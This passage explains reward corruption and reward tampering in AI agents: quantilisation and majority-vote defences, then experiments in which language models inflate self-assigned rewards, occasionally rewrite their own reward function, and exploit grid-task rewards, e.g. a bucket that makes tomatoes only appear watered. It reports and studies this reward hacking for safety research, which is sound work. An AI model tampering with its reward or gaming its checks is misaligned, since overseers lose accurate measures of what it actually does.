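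If the robot always takes the same action, it loses 0.2 per step in one of the two cases. Choosing by coin toss limits the loss to 0.1 per step in both cases, and no policy can guarantee less. The general theorem also relies on a pair of cases, the second of which replaces every true reward $\dot r$ with $1-\dot r$. If all true rewards and corruptions are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible worst-case regret.

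Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't solve the problem by itself. The paper constructs tasks in which at most two states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state, and high rewards are plentiful. An agent that maximises observed reward can still have a regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt, which is 0.9 for ten states. An agent that uses the observed rewards only as evidence to infer the true ones does no better. It can learn about a state's reward only by being in that state, so it never gets evidence against a high reward observed in a corrupt state.

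Richer data can solve this problem by letting the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in other states, as when the robot asks a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. If at most $q$ states corrupt what the agent learns there, it can find a state's true reward by taking a majority vote over reports from more than $2q$ states. With one corrupt state, three reports are enough. A single report is enough if it comes from a state known to be safe, such as a laboratory. In either case, the agent can learn the true rewards in a finite expected time.

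This works for sensor errors, which depend on where the agent is. It doesn't work if the person in the kitchen is wrong about showers, because the same mistake would appear in every report.

If richer data isn't available, the agent can optimise less strictly. A quantilising agent picks at random among the states with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, instead of going to the state with the highest. Under the same favourable conditions, the best choice of $\delta$ limits the regret per step to

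$$1 - \big(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\big)^2,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. With one corrupt state among 1,000, $\delta$ is about 0.97. At least 32 states reach this threshold, so the agent picks the corrupt one at most about 3% of the time, and the regret is at most 0.06. If 10% of the states are corrupt, the bound is 0.53.

Randomness helps because any agent that searches for the maximum reward is drawn to false high rewards. The defence fails if an agent rewrites its reward function, because the observed reward can then be wrong in every state it visits afterwards, and corrupt states are no longer rare. The version of quantilisation for agents that can't stay in a good state also requires too much computation to be practical.

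### Experiments with language models

Africa and Ting tested what happens when a language model controls its own reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with REINFORCE for 500 rounds on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the reward was an external score. In a second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect. In a third, the model's grade was the reward.

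On summaries, the Llama model whose own grades set its reward soon reached an average reward of about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When an external score set the reward, both were about 0.20. The model's grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, but the link to the reward added about 0.37. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, grades that set the reward were inflated by only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right.

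The result supports the argument for tampering in a setting where the first two premises hold by design, but it is also compatible with Turner's objection. Models already give themselves high grades sometimes, so training only has to strengthen an existing behaviour, which doesn't require the model to desire reward. However, both models are small, and writing a higher number is about the simplest tampering possible.

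Rewriting the code of a reward function takes more steps, and language models rarely did it in one experiment. In 2024 Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, then tested whether the models would rewrite their own reward function, which they had never been trained to do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models did so in fewer than 1% of trials. Neither retraining them not to game the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

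Uuk and colleagues criticise the training set-up as artificial. A developer might never train a model on such a sequence of tasks, so the experiment shows that models can learn to tamper but not how often they would under ordinary conditions. They rate the evidence as "weakly plausible", which describes its quality and direction and is not an estimate of probability. Still, the result is evidence against a narrow reading of Turner's objection, because the models' tampering went beyond anything training had directly rewarded.

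Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of small grid tasks designed for safety research. In one task, Tomato Watering, the agent should water tomato plants but can also use a bucket that makes all the plants appear watered, which is input tampering. The observed reward counts the plants that appear watered, and the hidden reward counts the plants that are watered. The table gives averages over 100 episodes.

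| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Three of the four models got more observed than hidden reward, although none came near the possible observed reward of about 55. The prompts didn't explain the task or its rewards, so the gap doesn't show that the models used the bucket to raise their reward. Safe behaviour alone is also weak evidence of motive. In another grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent safety score for not resisting a shutdown, but only because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect.

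Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning on other grids. In a version of the boat race, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over one rewarded tile. Their observed reward rose to about 22 and their hidden reward ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. The models settled on this exploit before discovering that laps earned more reward. Prompts that encouraged exploration didn't prevent the same kind of failure in another grid. These results suggest that models learn whichever rewarding behaviour they find first, which would make tampering more likely where it is easy to find. However, the models were exploiting an intact reward, so the results don't show whether training would increase tampering.

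### The agent and the outside attacker compared

An outsider and the agent itself can produce the same false reward signal. In the example with two actions whose true rewards are 1 and 0.6, suppose the agent receives 1.1 for the second action. Q-learning makes the same update no matter who raised the reward, and the agent learns to prefer the worse action.

An agent that tampers with its own reward is limited by what its actions can affect and by the reward it gives up while preparing. These limits loosen as its abilities grow, unlike an outside attacker's fixed budget.

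| | Outside attacker | The agent itself |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the false reward | Someone with access to the reward signal | The agent's own actions |
| Motive | Damage or a target policy | A higher observed reward, or a habit that training has strengthened |
| Limit | Size or number of changes | What the agent can reach, and the cost of getting there |
| Suitable defences | Filtering, corruption-robust learning | Removing access, judging plans by the current reward function, feedback from other sources |

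Corruption-robust learning shows why an agent that tampers with its own reward calls for different defences from an outside attacker. The learner described earlier tolerates a total corruption of 41. Raising the reward of the second action from 0.6 to 1.1 uses up 0.5 of that total each time, so the guarantee no longer holds after 82 such rewards. An outsider may run out of opportunities before then, but an agent that has rewritten its reward function gets the false reward at every step without further effort. Clipping rewards to their normal range doesn't help either, because the agent can set its reward to the highest value in that range.

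Some defences work against both outside attackers and the agent itself. For example, using several independent sensors makes it harder for either to falsify the reward function's input by covering a camera. The sensors have to be out of reach of both, which is difficult to arrange for a robot that carries its own cameras.
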